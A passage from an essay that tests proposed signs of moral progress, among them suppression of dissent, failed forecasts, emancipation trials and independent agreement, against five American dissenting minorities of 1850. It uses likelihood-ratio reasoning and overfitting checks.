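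First Things' *Moral Blind Spots* argues that Appiah's list omits the denial of a group of human beings' worth, which separates slavery from the drinking that Prohibition banned. A commentary from Oxfam calls it curious that he omits the needless infliction of suffering. Adding either criterion would favour abolitionists over prohibitionists. But many Americans in 1850 did not accept that slaves had equal worth, so the grader would again have to settle who counts before using the first criterion. Needless suffering is easier to observe, although temperance crusaders could also point to plenty of it in drunkards' homes.

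Catholic immigration does not show the second sign, because its defenders had a moral argument that Americans already accepted. The Constitution forbade religious tests for federal office, and people who had fled hunger or persecution had a claim to fair treatment. For the third sign, nativists could have quoted the abolitionist Grimké, who told her readers that Catholics and slaveholders both kept the Bible from ordinary people, and that neither system could "bear the light". But she was criticizing the Church, while the nativists wanted to restrict the rights of immigrants. The Church's leaders had not avoided argument either. Before he became bishop of New York, John Hughes debated a Presbyterian minister, John Breckinridge, at length in print and in public.

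The Union is a harder case. Webster had a serious constitutional argument against secession, but Unionists also relied heavily on reverence for the founders and fear of civil war. In his March speech, Webster said he would rather hear of war, pestilence and famine than of secession from senators. Northern Unionists also avoided looking closely at what the Fugitive Slave Act did to the people it returned to slavery. The Act's effects on those people support Garrison's reason for dissolving the Union and count against Rhett's.

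Most Americans went on ploughing and building churches in 1843 out of habit, and few of them had studied Miller's calculations. There is little evidence that the Millerites' neighbours avoided the subject because they feared what they would find, and the grader needs some before accepting the charge of strategic ignorance that a Millerite could make. People cannot investigate every prediction that reaches them, and ministers who did read Miller answered him from the Bible.

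### Gag rules, burned mail and speech laws

Suppression is a natural fourth sign. A majority that forbids an argument goes further than one that ignores it, and a law or vote forbidding it is easier to document than a person's reasons for not reading it.

In the summer of 1835 the American Anti-Slavery Society mailed newspapers and pamphlets to prominent white Southerners. Men broke into the post office at Charleston, South Carolina, and burned the mailings. The city's postmaster asked Amos Kendall, the postmaster general, what to do with such mail. Time quotes Kendall's reply that people have an obligation to the laws but a higher one to their communities.

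*The Post-Office Controversy*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, reprints the arguments that followed. President Andrew Jackson asked Congress to ban "incendiary publications" from the Southern mails. Calhoun's Senate committee objected that this would violate the freedom of the press and endanger the South. If Congress could decide which papers were incendiary, the committee argued, it could also decide that abolitionist papers were not, and force Southerners to let them in. Calhoun proposed instead that postmasters should obey the laws of the state where the mail was going. Hiland Hall replied in a House minority report that under such a rule one state might ban Catholic doctrine and another Protestant. Congress passed neither proposal. An 1836 act barred postmasters from "unlawfully" withholding mail but did not define the term, and many postmasters general let them go on withholding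 antislavery papers wherever state law banned them.

Abolitionists also sent petitions to Congress. In May 1836 the House of Representatives voted 117 to 68 to set aside every paper about slavery without printing it or sending it to a committee. The resolution's preamble, in the National Constitution Center's *The Gag Rules*, gives the purpose as "restoring tranquility to the public mind". According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, the House renewed this gag rule each session and made it a standing rule in 1840. *Gag Rule in Congress* (Gruberg, 2009) reports that Northern Democrats who supported the rule objected that the petitions were inflammatory and wasted time. John Quincy Adams, a former president then serving in the House, fought the rule for eight years and won its repeal in 1844 by 108 votes to 80.

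The Senate never adopted a formal gag rule, but senators could avoid debating each petition's contents by voting on whether to consider receiving it. Calhoun openly gave the reason in his 1837 speech, warning that if the Senate received the petitions, abolitionists would next want a committee to deliberate on them.

State laws went further. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Abolitionists and Free Speech* reports that Missouri banned all abolitionist expression in 1837, and that within a couple of years every Southern state had some restriction. An 1848 Virginia law allowed a year in jail and a $500 fine for any free person who maintained that owners had no right of property in their slaves. That December a minister named Bacon told his congregation that stealing a neighbour's corn was not as bad as taking a human being and keeping him all his life for no pay. McLeod had made nearly the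 same comparison in his sermon against slavery. Virginia prosecutors indicted Bacon, and a jury convicted him. In *Bacon v. Commonwealth* (1850), the appeal judge, Lomax, wrote that the court should order a new trial because Bacon had not plainly denied anyone's right of property and courts should read such laws narrowly.

None of the other minorities faced anything comparable.

| Practice and its opponents | Familiar arguments | Tradition or necessity in place of moral argument | Avoiding facts | Suppression |
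|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery (abolitionists) | Yes | Often, but not from Calhoun | Yes | By Congress, states and postmasters |
| Drinking (temperance crusaders) | Yes | Mostly, though less so for legal sale | Yes | Rare, as in Cheever's libel case |
| Catholic immigration (nativists) | Yes | No | Little evidence | Little |
| The Union (fire-eaters) | Yes | Partly | Partly | Little |
| Ordinary religious life (Millerites) | Yes | Partly | Little evidence | By some churches |

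Officials sometimes refused to hear calls for disunion, but mainly when they came from abolitionists. Civil War Notebook's *No Union with Slaveholders* (2025) reprints a complaint that George Boutwell, a Massachusetts legislator, would not present a request for a hearing on petitions to dissolve the Union. In February 1850 the Senate argued over similar petitions from the North. *U S Senate*, a newspaper report in Utah Digital Newspapers, ends with the hope of never hearing of another, since Congress had no power to dissolve the Union. Meanwhile, the fire-eaters held a convention at Nashville and won seats in Congress, and in much of the South they or their allies suppressed other people's arguments.

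### Why people refuse to debate

Joshi's *The Epistemic Significance of Social Pressure* explains why suppression should make people less sure of the belief it protects. In his example, three engineers look after a dam that local politicians are proud of. They all know the same two good reasons to think it will hold. Each also knows a different reason to think it will break, but keeps quiet to avoid trouble. If the reasons are equally strong, each engineer counts two against one and concludes that the dam is safe, although together they have three reasons to expect it to break and only two to expect it to hold.

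White Southerners could have been in the same position. A merchant might have known how traders separated families, a doctor might have treated whipping injuries, and a minister might have had private doubts about Leviticus. If they all kept quiet, each could sincerely think that the case for slavery was strong and his own doubt a small exception. Someone who knew about the Virginia law should therefore have trusted Virginians' agreement about slavery less, even without hearing any of the suppressed arguments.

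People also suppress claims because they think them false, dangerous or silly, and sometimes they are right. Kendall said that the abolitionist papers contained false accounts and would provoke murder and slave revolt. Both concerns had some basis. In 1831 Nat Turner had led a rebellion in Virginia that killed more than fifty white people, and in 1838 the American Anti-Slavery Society had to withdraw the narrative of James Williams. Even opponents of the gag rule accepted some limits. The First Amendment Encyclopedia describes an 1840 speech in which William Slade, an antislavery congressman from Vermont, conceded that legislatures could reject petitions that asked for something absurd or plainly unconstitutional, but denied that antislavery petitions did so.

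In other cases, too, suppression is not a reliable sign that a view is true. In 1838 Massachusetts jailed the freethinker Abner Kneeland for blasphemy, and few Christians would regard his sentence as evidence against God. The Boston minister William Ellery Channing may have been right when he wrote in 1835 that "the greatest truths are often the most unpopular and exasperating", but many falsehoods are too.

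Joshi allows an exception when experts have already examined a misleading claim and can explain why it fails, as with a small, badly designed study that seems to link a vaccine to autism. Discouraging people from spreading such a claim may then do more good than harm. But the experts must be free to disagree. A Southern minister who assured his congregation that he had weighed the abolitionists' arguments faced the same laws and pressure from neighbours as everyone else, so the congregation had little reason to rely on his assurance. In *The Censor's Burden*, Joshi adds that knowing a claim is false is not enough to justify censoring it.

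A grader can also check whether the majority suppresses arguments that don't pose the danger it cites. If Southern officials had feared only revolt, they would have had little reason to object to arguments that weren't addressed to slaves. But *Ablaze* (2022) describes the reaction in 1849 when William Brisbane, the former slaveholder, wrote pamphlets for white South Carolinians who owned no slaves. The pamphlets complained that a few rich planters monopolised political office and left other white men with poor prospects, and most did not call for immediate abolition. A crowd at Pendleton took thirty-eight of them from the post office and burned them. John Barrett, a young man who had helped to distribute such pamphlets, spent the summer in jail and died while awaiting trial. The *New York Tribune* concluded that slaveholders wanted to keep people from reading facts that they could not answer.

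The *Tribune* was not neutral, and some slaveholders answered their critics, as Fuller answered Wayland. But fear of revolt does not explain the burning of pamphlets about unequal representation, or a law against denying that people could be property. The breadth of the suppression is better evidence that the slaveholders had a weak case than the fact that it happened. On this test, suppression probably has a likelihood ratio well above 1, and it favours the abolitionists more clearly than any of Appiah's three signs does.

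### A defence under strain

Suppression also depends on how much trouble the dissenters can cause, so a criterion that relies on it will overlook dissenters who are too few to frighten the majority. The House adopted its gag rule because petitions were arriving in large numbers, and over the years they carried hundreds of thousands of signatures. Nobody in Congress proposed a rule against the American Vegetarian Society, which was founded at a small meeting in New York in May 1850. Appiah lists industrial meat production as a candidate for future condemnation, so he may think the vegetarians had a point, but meat-eaters in 1850 had no need to silence them.

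When the signs do appear, they show that a practice's defenders are struggling to justify it, not which of its opponents is right. Suppose an observer in 1850 thinks it 70% likely that slavery is acceptable, 15% likely that it should end gradually, 10% likely that colonization is the answer, and 5% likely that emancipation should begin at once. After learning about the gag rule, the burned mail and the Virginia law, she lowers the first figure to 50%. If this evidence doesn't help her choose among the other three views, they rise in proportion, to 25%, about 17% and about 8%. She now seriously doubts that slavery is acceptable, but she still considers immediate emancipation the least likely of the four views to be right. To change that ranking, she would need evidence about what happens when slaves are freed, which Calhoun's refusal to discuss the subject doesn't provide.

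## Failed predictions, practical trials and independent agreement

By 1850 Americans had some evidence about what happens after slaves are freed, because Britain had begun emancipating about 800,000 people in its colonies sixteen years earlier. A grader can use such evidence without deciding who has the better moral argument. People who disagreed about whether Leviticus justified slavery could still agree that the date given in a prediction had passed, that a colony had stayed peaceful, or that another country had changed its law.

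### Miller's calculation

Miller's forecast from the 2,300 days of Daniel 8:14 had five steps:

1. A day in prophecy means a year, as in Numbers 14:34 and Ezekiel 4:6, so the period lasts 2,300 years.
2. It begins together with the "seventy weeks" of Daniel 9, which start with an order to rebuild Jerusalem.
3. That order is the decree of the Persian king Artaxerxes I in 457 BC.
4. The period therefore ends in 1843, since 2,300 − 457 = 1,843.
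5. The sanctuary is the earth or the church, and Christ will cleanse it by fire when he returns.

The link to the seventy weeks seemed to let Miller check his work. Seventy weeks are 490 days, and subtracting 457 from 490 gives AD 33, a common date for the crucifixion. If the first part of the prophecy had come true on time, a reader might expect the rest to do the same.

But the Bible mentions four Persian decrees about Jerusalem, which interpreters dated to 536, 519, 457 and 444 BC. Subtracting these from 2,300 gives 1764, 1781, 1843 and 1856, so Miller's end date depended on which decree he picked. He was also a year out, because there is no year zero between 1 BC and AD 1, so 2,300 full years from 457 BC end in 1844. According to *The Prophetic Faith of Our Fathers, vol. 4*, Miller calculated that another of Daniel's periods, 1,335 days, also ended in 1843. He had to choose a starting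 year for that one too (AD 508), so the agreement between the two sums is weak support for either.

Miller eventually said that Christ would come between 21 March 1843 and 21 March 1844. According to the University of Virginia Library's *The Second Coming 1843*, an entire issue of the *New York Daily Tribune* explained and criticised his views in March 1843, so the forecast was on public record before it failed. When the year ran out, believers used a different Jewish calendar to move the date to 18 April. Miller then admitted his error in print, though he still thought the day was near. In August a preacher named Samuel Snow told a camp meeting in Exeter, New Hampshire, that the right date was 22 October. Ordinary believers quickly accepted this date, but most leaders held back until a few weeks before it.

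Nothing happened on 22 October, and the movement broke up. Many people gave up the belief, while others set new dates in 1845. Hundreds joined the Shakers, a celibate sect who thought Christ had already returned as their founder, Ann Lee. Miller and Himes met other leaders at Albany in April 1845 and kept the general hope of a Second Coming. Another group, which grew into the Seventh-day Adventists, decided that they had the right date but had misunderstood the event. They believed the sanctuary was in heaven and Christ had begun to cleanse it on 22 October.

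Nobody can check the Adventists' revised belief, so a grader should write a forecast down before its date and hold the group to the original wording. They may keep the belief, but they get no credit for a successful prediction.

### Forecasts by the other groups

None of the other four groups had named a day, but all had made claims about the future that people could compare with events.

| Minority | Forecast | How it stood at the end of 1850 |
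|---|---|---|
| Abolitionists | Slaveholders will repent when they hear the truth | Failing: the number of slaves had risen from 2 million in 1830 to 3.2 million |
| Abolitionists | Freed slaves will live peacefully | Correct so far in the British colonies |
| Abolitionists | Free workers will produce more than slaves | Wrong for sugar in Jamaica |
| Temperance crusaders | Poverty and crime will fall as drinking falls | Drinking had fallen a good deal; the rest was unclear |
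| Nativists | Catholic rulers will use immigrants to control the republic | No sign of it |
| Fire-eaters | Emancipation will bring massacre and ruin | Wrong about massacre, partly right about plantation profits |
| Fire-eaters | Agitation over slavery will destroy the Union | Undecided |

The nativist forecast looked especially weak. Morse had suspected the Austrian chancellor, Metternich, and the Pope of plotting to undermine the United States, but in 1848 revolution drove Metternich out of Vienna and the Pope out of Rome. The Pope returned in April 1850 only because French troops had retaken the city for him. The war with Mexico from 1846 to 1848 had also tested whether Catholic immigrants would fight for their new country against a Catholic one. Nativists could cite the perhaps two hundred soldiers, many of them Irish, who deserted and fought for Mexico, but thousands of other Catholic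 immigrants stayed in the American army.

Abolitionists had a poor record of predicting politics. Garrison hoped to persuade slaveholders, but hardly any listened. In the Asterisk interview, Christopher Brown says British campaigners expected slavery to decline steadily once Parliament banned the slave trade, which did not happen. Calhoun, on the other hand, warned the Senate in March 1850 that agitation over slavery would end in disunion if nothing stopped it, and he was proved right ten years later.

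It makes more sense to count a forecast only as far as the group's moral claim depends on it, since simply counting successful forecasts might have favored Calhoun over Garrison. Miller's message depended almost entirely on the date he predicted. Slaveholders' refusal to repent did not make slavery any less wrong, and Calhoun's skill at predicting a quarrel had no bearing on whether his side was just. The claim that freedom would lead to bloodshed did matter to the moral case, because many people who disliked slavery tolerated it for that reason.

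### Experiments in living

Anderson thinks that people can test moral rules by living under them. She takes the idea from Dewey, who thought that a value judgment implies a prediction that people will value the results of acting in a certain way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* sums this up as "try it, you'll like it". An argument can make a rule plausible, but people confirm it by practicing it and looking at the consequences for everyone. Even then they should hold it provisionally, in case wider experience contradicts it.

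Anderson calls such trials "experiments in living", a phrase from John Stuart Mill. As with moral argument, Anderson wants everyone affected to take part, in this case by helping to design and interpret the experiments. A planter and a field hand may disagree about whether the same colony is a success.

Britain's colonial secretary, Edward Stanley, used similar language when he proposed emancipation to Parliament in 1833, calling it a "mighty experiment". Gabriel (2023), in the *Introduction* to a book on the American debate about British emancipation, explains that the law made most enslaved people "apprentices" from 1 August 1834. Planters still controlled them, and they became fully free only in 1838.

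Antigua's legislature skipped the apprenticeship and freed about 30,000 people at once. This was close to what the American immediatists wanted, except that Parliament compensated the owners. In 1837 the American Anti-Slavery Society sent two investigators, James Thome and Horace Kimball, to Antigua, Barbados and Jamaica. They described a peaceful first day of freedom in Antigua and quoted planters who now preferred free labour. Thome and Kimball were partisans, but the planters had no obvious reason to flatter abolitionists. Opponents also could not point to a massacre by freed people in any of the colonies.

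The worst recent violence had happened under slavery. After a revolt in Jamaica at the end of 1831, the authorities executed several hundred slaves, and one missionary guessed that militiamen had killed as many as two thousand more. Haiti, the example defenders of slavery preferred, was better evidence of the danger of keeping people enslaved than of freeing them. Its revolution had killed tens of thousands of people, but the Haitians had risen against slavery in 1791 and fought again from 1802, when Napoleon's army came to restore French control and slavery.

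### The fall in sugar output

The sugar figures were much less welcome to abolitionists. In the early 1840s Jamaica produced about half as much sugar a year as in the last decade of slavery, and British Guiana's output fell almost as far. In Barbados and Antigua, production held steady or rose slightly. American opponents of abolition called emancipation in the colonies a failure. Gabriel describes how abolitionists answered with missionary letters, colonial reports and parliamentary papers.

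Land was one reason the colonies differed. In Jamaica many freed people could leave the plantations and farm for themselves in the hills. In Barbados planters owned nearly all the land, so most people had to keep working for them. Planters also blamed Parliament's 1846 vote to phase out the tariff advantage that had protected colonial sugar against slave-grown sugar from Cuba and Brazil. The change hurt them badly, but it cannot explain a fall that had started years earlier.

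We would also expect output to fall if the slaves had been working harder than they wanted to. Suppose 100 slaves each work 60 hours a week in the cane fields. After emancipation, 30 leave to raise food or look after children, and the other 70 cut their hours to 45. Total work in the fields drops by nearly half, from 6,000 hours to 3,150, although nobody works less efficiently. The planter and the customs officer would record a disastrous fall in sugar, but their figures would leave out the food that the people who left now grow for themselves. Those people may be eating better than before.

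The abolitionists had invited this dispute by the way they judged the experiment. Gabriel identifies two measures they used: whether freed people became more productive, and whether their education, religion and morals improved. Freed people who struck for better terms or left the plantations were acting on their own idea of freedom, which did not always match either measure. A fair judge would have found the abolitionists wrong about Jamaican sugar and right about peace. Peace matters more to the moral case, because few people would say that a man may be enslaved to keep sugar cheap.

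The Northern states were a longer but less demanding trial. Pennsylvania had passed a gradual emancipation law in 1780, and by 1850 slavery had almost disappeared from the North, though the census still found 236 slaves in New Jersey. No race war followed, and the North had grown richer than ever. A Southerner could object that black people were less than 2% of the North's population but a majority in South Carolina, though this objection did not apply to the British colonies, since slaves had made up more than four-fifths of Jamaica's people.

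The nativists' fears had also been tested. Britain had let Catholics sit in Parliament since 1829. By 1850, after the same 21 years that nativists wanted immigrants to wait for the vote, Parliament was still Protestant and the Pope did not control it. Secession to protect slavery had no trial that a grader could examine. Slavery had lasted two centuries in America, but enslaved people, who had the most to say about its results, could not report them freely.

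### Voluntary abstinence

Temperance crusaders could point to a very large trial of their ideas, since well over a million Americans had pledged to give up spirits by 1835. Some of the best evidence came from American marine insurers, who had no commitment to the cause. In the 1830s they began to return 5% of the premium to owners whose ships sailed without spirits. Insurers lose money when they misjudge risks, so the discount suggests that sober crews lost fewer ships. In Ireland, legal sales of spirits fell by more than half between 1838 and 1842, during Theobald Mathew's campaign, although higher taxes and illegal distilling may explain part of the drop.

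People chose whether to sign a temperance pledge, and a man who was ready to change his life might have prospered without signing. West Indian emancipation doesn't have this weakness as a trial, because it freed everyone enslaved in a colony, whatever their character. Many who signed pledges also went back to drinking, which is hard to interpret because a drunkard who relapses may still believe he was better off sober.

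The evidence on legal force was thinner and less favourable. In 1838 Massachusetts banned the sale of spirits in quantities under fifteen gallons, which stopped a labourer from buying a glass but let a rich man fill his cellar. Sellers got around the law, one famously by charging visitors to see a striped pig and giving each of them a free drink. The legislature repealed the law in 1840. Supporters could say that two years was too short and the exemption for the rich unfair. The trial showed only that one bad law had failed, and a grader in 1850 could not have ruled out that a better one would work. Later evidence was also unfavourable, since Norway, Finland and the United States each gave up national prohibition within fourteen years of adopting it.

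### Abolition abroad

Several governments had already made slavery illegal by the cut-off, for a variety of reasons.

| Place | Year | Main circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Haiti | 1793 | A slave revolt in what was then a French colony |
| Chile, Central America, Mexico | 1823, 1824, 1829 | Independence from Spain |
| Most of the British Empire | 1834 | Mass petitions and slave revolts |
| Uruguay | 1842–46 | A civil war in which both sides needed soldiers |
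| Tunisia | 1846 | A ruler's decree, with British encouragement |
| Sweden's Caribbean colony | 1847 | A vote by the Swedish parliament to pay the owners |
| French colonies | 1848 | Revolution in Paris |
| Danish Caribbean colonies | 1848 | A slave revolt |

Slavery was still legal in Brazil, Cuba and the Dutch colonies. It also survived in other parts of South America, where several republics had passed laws that freed enslaved people gradually. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview, Anderson explains that most Latin American governments chose gradual emancipation, often with compensation, to secure slave owners' cooperation.

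This list is stronger evidence if the governments decided independently. Suppose a country is 1.5 times as likely to abolish a practice if the practice is wrong as if it is acceptable. If ten countries abolish it independently, the combined likelihood ratio is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. If nine of them copied the tenth, the ratio is still 1.5.

Brown thinks the decisions were far from independent. He told Asterisk that no country abolished slavery without the example or the force of the British Empire. According to the notes to his interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, there should have been several lasting and successful campaigns against slavery if abolition had been inevitable, since many civilisations had slaves who rebelled and thinkers who doubted slavery, but only one ever began, in eighteenth-century Britain.

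Brown's claim about British influence seems slightly too strong. The slaves of Haiti freed themselves before Britain abolished the slave trade or slavery, and Pennsylvania passed its abolition law seven years before the British campaign began. But he is right about much of what came later. Brazil banned the import of slaves in September 1850, a few months after British warships attacked slave ships in its harbours. The ban is better evidence of British naval power than of what Brazilians had come to believe. An observer might fairly count two or three separate origins, which in the example above gives a likelihood ratio between 2 and 3.5.

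A society's decision to change a practice is more informative than a custom nobody has reconsidered. Societies that had never heard of each other had accepted slavery for thousands of years, and a grader who simply counted them would have sided with the fire-eaters, the proslavery extremists of the American South. But most of those societies had never tried doing without slaves, and far fewer had decided to change.

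### Temperance, anti-Catholicism and 1844 abroad

Temperance had spread at least as widely as abolition. By 1850 there were temperance societies in Britain, Ireland, Scandinavia, Australia and New Zealand, many of which had received American advice or literature. People had also argued for abstinence independently of American ministers. Islam had forbidden wine for twelve centuries, many Buddhists avoided alcohol, and Native Americans had campaigned against the rum trade since at least 1737. Temperance would have scored higher than abolition on independent agreement alone.

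Nativists had allies abroad too. The Swiss banned the Jesuits, a Catholic religious order, in their constitution of 1848. When the Pope appointed bishops to new English dioceses in the autumn of 1850, English crowds burned him in effigy. Most of this hostility had a common source in the Reformation, so it hardly counts as independent agreement. But nativists could add that the Catholic kings of Portugal, France and Spain had expelled the Jesuits in the eighteenth century. The expulsions counted against the Jesuits' political influence but did not show that an Irish labourer would be a disloyal voter.

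Even Miller's date had a parallel in Persia, where a young merchant known as the Báb declared himself the bearer of a new revelation in May 1844. Some Shia Muslims had been expecting their hidden leader, the twelfth imam, to return that year, a thousand Islamic years after he vanished. Neither group had borrowed from the other. But people have proposed so many dates for the end of the age that some are bound to coincide. Before being impressed by two that match, a grader should ask how many others had been proposed.

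### Judging a change by how it came about

If a count of countries is easy to distort, a grader could look at how each country came to change. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, recommends this as a way to recognise progress without assuming that one's own side is right. She argues that when a society changes its rules through learning or discovery, that is a reason to think the new rules are better. The two methods of learning she names are reducing bias and conducting experiments in living.

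The German philosopher Rahel Jaeggi goes further in her book *Progress and Regression*. She argues that progress is itself a kind of learning, in which people respond to a crisis by coming to understand their situation more fully. With this account, she hopes to avoid ranking societies by how closely they resemble the modern West.

Sauer (2025), in *Trust the Process*, replies that learning is neither sufficient nor necessary for progress. The Nazi officials who met at Wannsee in 1942 were drawing on experience to solve the problem of how to murder millions of people. And when a country opens marriage to gay couples, things get better even if nobody has become better at solving problems. Sauer thinks a good change would still be good if somebody had brought it about by force.

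Both objections have counterparts in the 1850 comparison. Edmund Ruffin, a pro-slavery secessionist, was one of the best agricultural experimenters in America. He found that marl, a soil rich in lime, restored worn-out land in Virginia, which helped slave plantations stay profitable. His discoveries did not make slavery more just. Jamaica's planters accepted emancipation because Parliament imposed it, but that did not make the people they had enslaved any less free.

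Fuerstein (2025) raises a different difficulty in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*: people call a change "learning" only when they already agree with its result. Opponents of immigration in the United States and Germany say experience has taught them that mass immigration failed. Fuerstein thinks they are badly wrong, but admits that he bases this on his own views about immigration, not on how they reached theirs. A nativist in Philadelphia in 1844 could have said just as sincerely that he had learned from experience.

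Anderson's position survives these objections better than Jaeggi's because Anderson treats a good process as evidence of progress and does not define progress by it. She would also reply that the officials at Wannsee had not reduced their bias or consulted their victims. That is a fair answer, but it assumes that the victims' judgments count, and a fire-eater who denied that slaves' judgments count would have called his own process sound.

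Sauer offers a simpler check, which he calls a "Millian test." It compares two ways of living by which one people prefer after trying both. He knows of no society that gave up slavery and later wanted it back. France is at least a partial exception, since it abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794 and Napoleon restored it in 1802. But Napoleon had never been a slave, so he had not tried both ways of living. The people of Haiti had lived both as slaves and as free people, and they fought a war rather than return to slavery.

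## Combining the criteria and checking them without hindsight

Each criterion so far either lets through some group besides the abolitionists or relies on a judgment that people in 1850 disputed. A designer could therefore require a group to pass several criteria before it gets extra weight.

A group's marks depend on which of its claims is graded, so the table below grades one claim per group. The abolitionists claimed that slavery must end, and the temperance crusaders that the law should ban the sale of alcohol. The nativists claimed that immigrants should wait twenty-one years to vote, the Millerites that Christ would return in 1843 or 1844, and the fire-eaters that slave states had the right to secede to protect slavery. "Disputed" means that two careful graders in 1850 could have followed the same rule and reached opposite results.

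| Minority | Arguments | Impartiality | Sacrifice | Testimony | Majority's conduct | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abolitionists | Disputed | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Temperance crusaders | Fail | Pass | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Nativists | Fail | Fail | Disputed | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Millerites | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Fire-eaters | Disputed | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

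The abolitionists' arguments are disputed because many graders would have denied that black people were equal. The testimony criterion gives no result for the Millerites, so they count as failing it.

### Which combinations isolate the abolitionists

If a strict grader counts every disputed cell as a fail, the abolitionists pass on testimony, the majority's conduct and outside evidence, and no other group passes on any of these. Impartiality and sacrifice don't single out the abolitionists, even together, because the Millerites also pass both. Adding argument quality to any combination would exclude the abolitionists too, because they fail it under this grading.

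If a lenient grader counts every disputed cell as a pass, the temperance crusaders fail only on argument quality, so a combination must include that criterion to exclude them. It also needs at least one other criterion to exclude the fire-eaters.

No combination of criteria therefore works for both graders, because the strict grader has to leave out argument quality and the lenient grader has to include it. If every disputed cell were graded against the abolitionists and in favour of the crusaders, no criterion in the table could separate the two groups, and a designer would have to give extra weight to both abolition and a ban on alcohol, or to neither.

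The result for the fire-eaters is much firmer, because they pass at most one criterion however a grader settles the disputed cells. Requiring any two criteria therefore excludes them, and the same is true of the nativists. The Millerites pass two, so requiring any three excludes them.

The best combination is probably testimony from the people a practice burdens, the majority's conduct and outside evidence, because each supplies something the others lack. Suppression of dissent suggests that the majority is struggling to defend the practice, but it doesn't show what should replace it. The people burdened can say what they want changed, and trials elsewhere can show whether the change brings the disaster its opponents predict. The ban on alcohol would pass this combined test only if a grader settled three separate disputes in its favour.

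The weakest result in this combination is the abolitionists' pass on testimony. A grader who followed Southern courts in refusing to let slaves testify against white people would have had almost no testimony to consider. The other two passes depend less on the grader's views about race. Someone who doubted black equality could still have seen that Virginia prosecuted a minister for a sermon, and that freed people in Antigua had not massacred anyone.

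### How often chance would do as well

With only five groups, even worthless criteria can look good. Suppose a grader flips a coin for each group to decide whether it passes. The abolitionists pass with probability 1/2 and the other four all fail with probability 1/16, so the probability that only the abolitionists pass is 1/32.

Pairs of worthless criteria isolate the abolitionists by luck more often than single ones do. The abolitionists pass both coin flips with probability 1/4. Each of the other four groups fails at least one with probability 3/4, so all four fail with probability (3/4)⁴, or about 0.32. A pair therefore isolates the abolitionists with probability of about 7.9%. Ten such criteria make 45 pairs, so we should expect about 3.6 pairs to do so.

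A designer who may combine any number of criteria has even more chances to find a match by luck. With six criteria decided by coin flips, at least one combination isolates the abolitionists about 54% of the time, and with ten criteria about 82%. Finding a combination that works is therefore very weak evidence that it would work on another question.

The table does better than this. For the strict grader, three columns isolate the abolitionists, a result that six independent coin flips would produce only about once in 1,800 attempts. But hindsight is a bigger worry than luck. Appiah derived his signs partly from slavery, and anyone who fills in the cells today knows which group should come out ahead. Criteria fitted to the abolitionists would produce the same table, and the coin-flip calculation cannot rule out that kind of fitting.

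### What each pass is worth

When a group passes a test, a designer should be more confident that it is right, but how much more depends on the share of dissenting groups that are right. Nobody has measured the real figures, but suppose for illustration that 5% of 1,000 dissenting groups are right, and that 80% of right groups and 20% of wrong ones pass the test. Right groups are then four times as likely to pass as wrong ones, which is a likelihood ratio of 4.

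| Stage | Right groups left | Wrong groups left | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| After one pass | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| After a second, independent pass | 32 | 38 | 46% |
| After a second, overlapping pass | 36 | 114 | 24% |

After one pass a group is still probably wrong, because wrong groups far outnumbered right ones at the start. A second independent pass raises the chance that it is right to 46%, and a third would raise it to 77%.

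The last row uses a second test that also passes 80% of right groups and 20% of wrong ones overall, but tends to pass the same groups as the first. Of the groups that passed the first test, 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones pass again, so the second pass has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. If the two tests always agreed, the second pass would leave the chance at 17%.

The criteria for 1850 overlap. Lovejoy's death, for example, counts as both sacrifice and suppression. A society that persecutes dissenters will produce martyrs whether the dissenters are right or wrong. Testimony and outside evidence also overlap when both depend on what freed people reported. The five criteria the abolitionists pass are therefore worth less than five independent ones, perhaps no more than two or three. To estimate how much a second criterion adds, a designer should ask how many of the wrong groups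 that passed the first also pass the second.

### Four more minorities from 1850

One way to check for overfitting is to try the combination on groups that played no part in choosing it. The first national women's rights convention met at Worcester, Massachusetts, in October 1850 and demanded equal legal rights, including the vote. The American Vegetarian Society had formed that May. The New England Non-Resistance Society, which Garrison helped to found in 1838, rejected all use of force, even in self-defence or by governments. The Mormons, followers of Joseph Smith, had moved west to Utah after his death. The Mormons need two rows, because the claim that Smith received revelations is separate from the claim that Mormons should be safe in their homes.

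| Minority and claim | Testimony | Majority's conduct | Outside evidence | Judgment today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's rights: equal legal rights and the vote | Disputed | Fail | Pass | Right |
| Vegetarians: nobody should kill animals for food | Disputed | Fail | Pass | Disputed |
| Non-resistants: nobody may use force | Fail | Fail | Disputed | Mostly judged wrong |
| Mormons: Smith's revelations are true | Fail | Pass | Fail | Few outside the church accept them |
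| Mormons: nobody should expel them for their religion | Pass | Pass | Pass | Right |

The combined criteria miss the women's rights convention. Women bore the burden of unequal laws and could not vote, but they disagreed about the remedy. In 1837 Catharine Beecher, a well-known teacher, argued that women should use their influence at home instead of campaigning in public. A grader might discount a wife's statement that she was content because she depended on her husband, but that reason doesn't apply to Beecher, who was unmarried and earned her own living.

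The convention also fails the criterion on the majority's conduct, because its opponents relied mostly on ridicule and no state made it a crime to argue for women's rights. Most men were not yet frightened enough to suppress the argument. The convention does better on outside evidence. New Jersey had let unmarried women with enough property vote until 1807, and its government had survived. In 1849 Elizabeth Blackwell graduated first in her class from a medical college in New York State.

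The vegetarians fail for similar reasons. Animals plainly struggled against slaughter, which is evidence of fear and pain but does not settle whether all killing for food is wrong. Nobody suppressed the vegetarians' case. Many Hindus had lived without meat for centuries, and members of a small church that moved from England to Philadelphia in 1817 also abstained, so people could evidently survive without it.

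People who had suffered violence mostly wanted others to stop using it, but they rarely gave up the right to use it themselves. Mexicans fought the American invasion of 1846, and Henry Highland Garnet urged slaves to resist. The non-resistants could cite Pennsylvania, which Quakers governed for about seventy years, mostly at peace with their Native neighbours. But frontier war broke out in the 1750s, and many Quakers left the legislature rather than support it.

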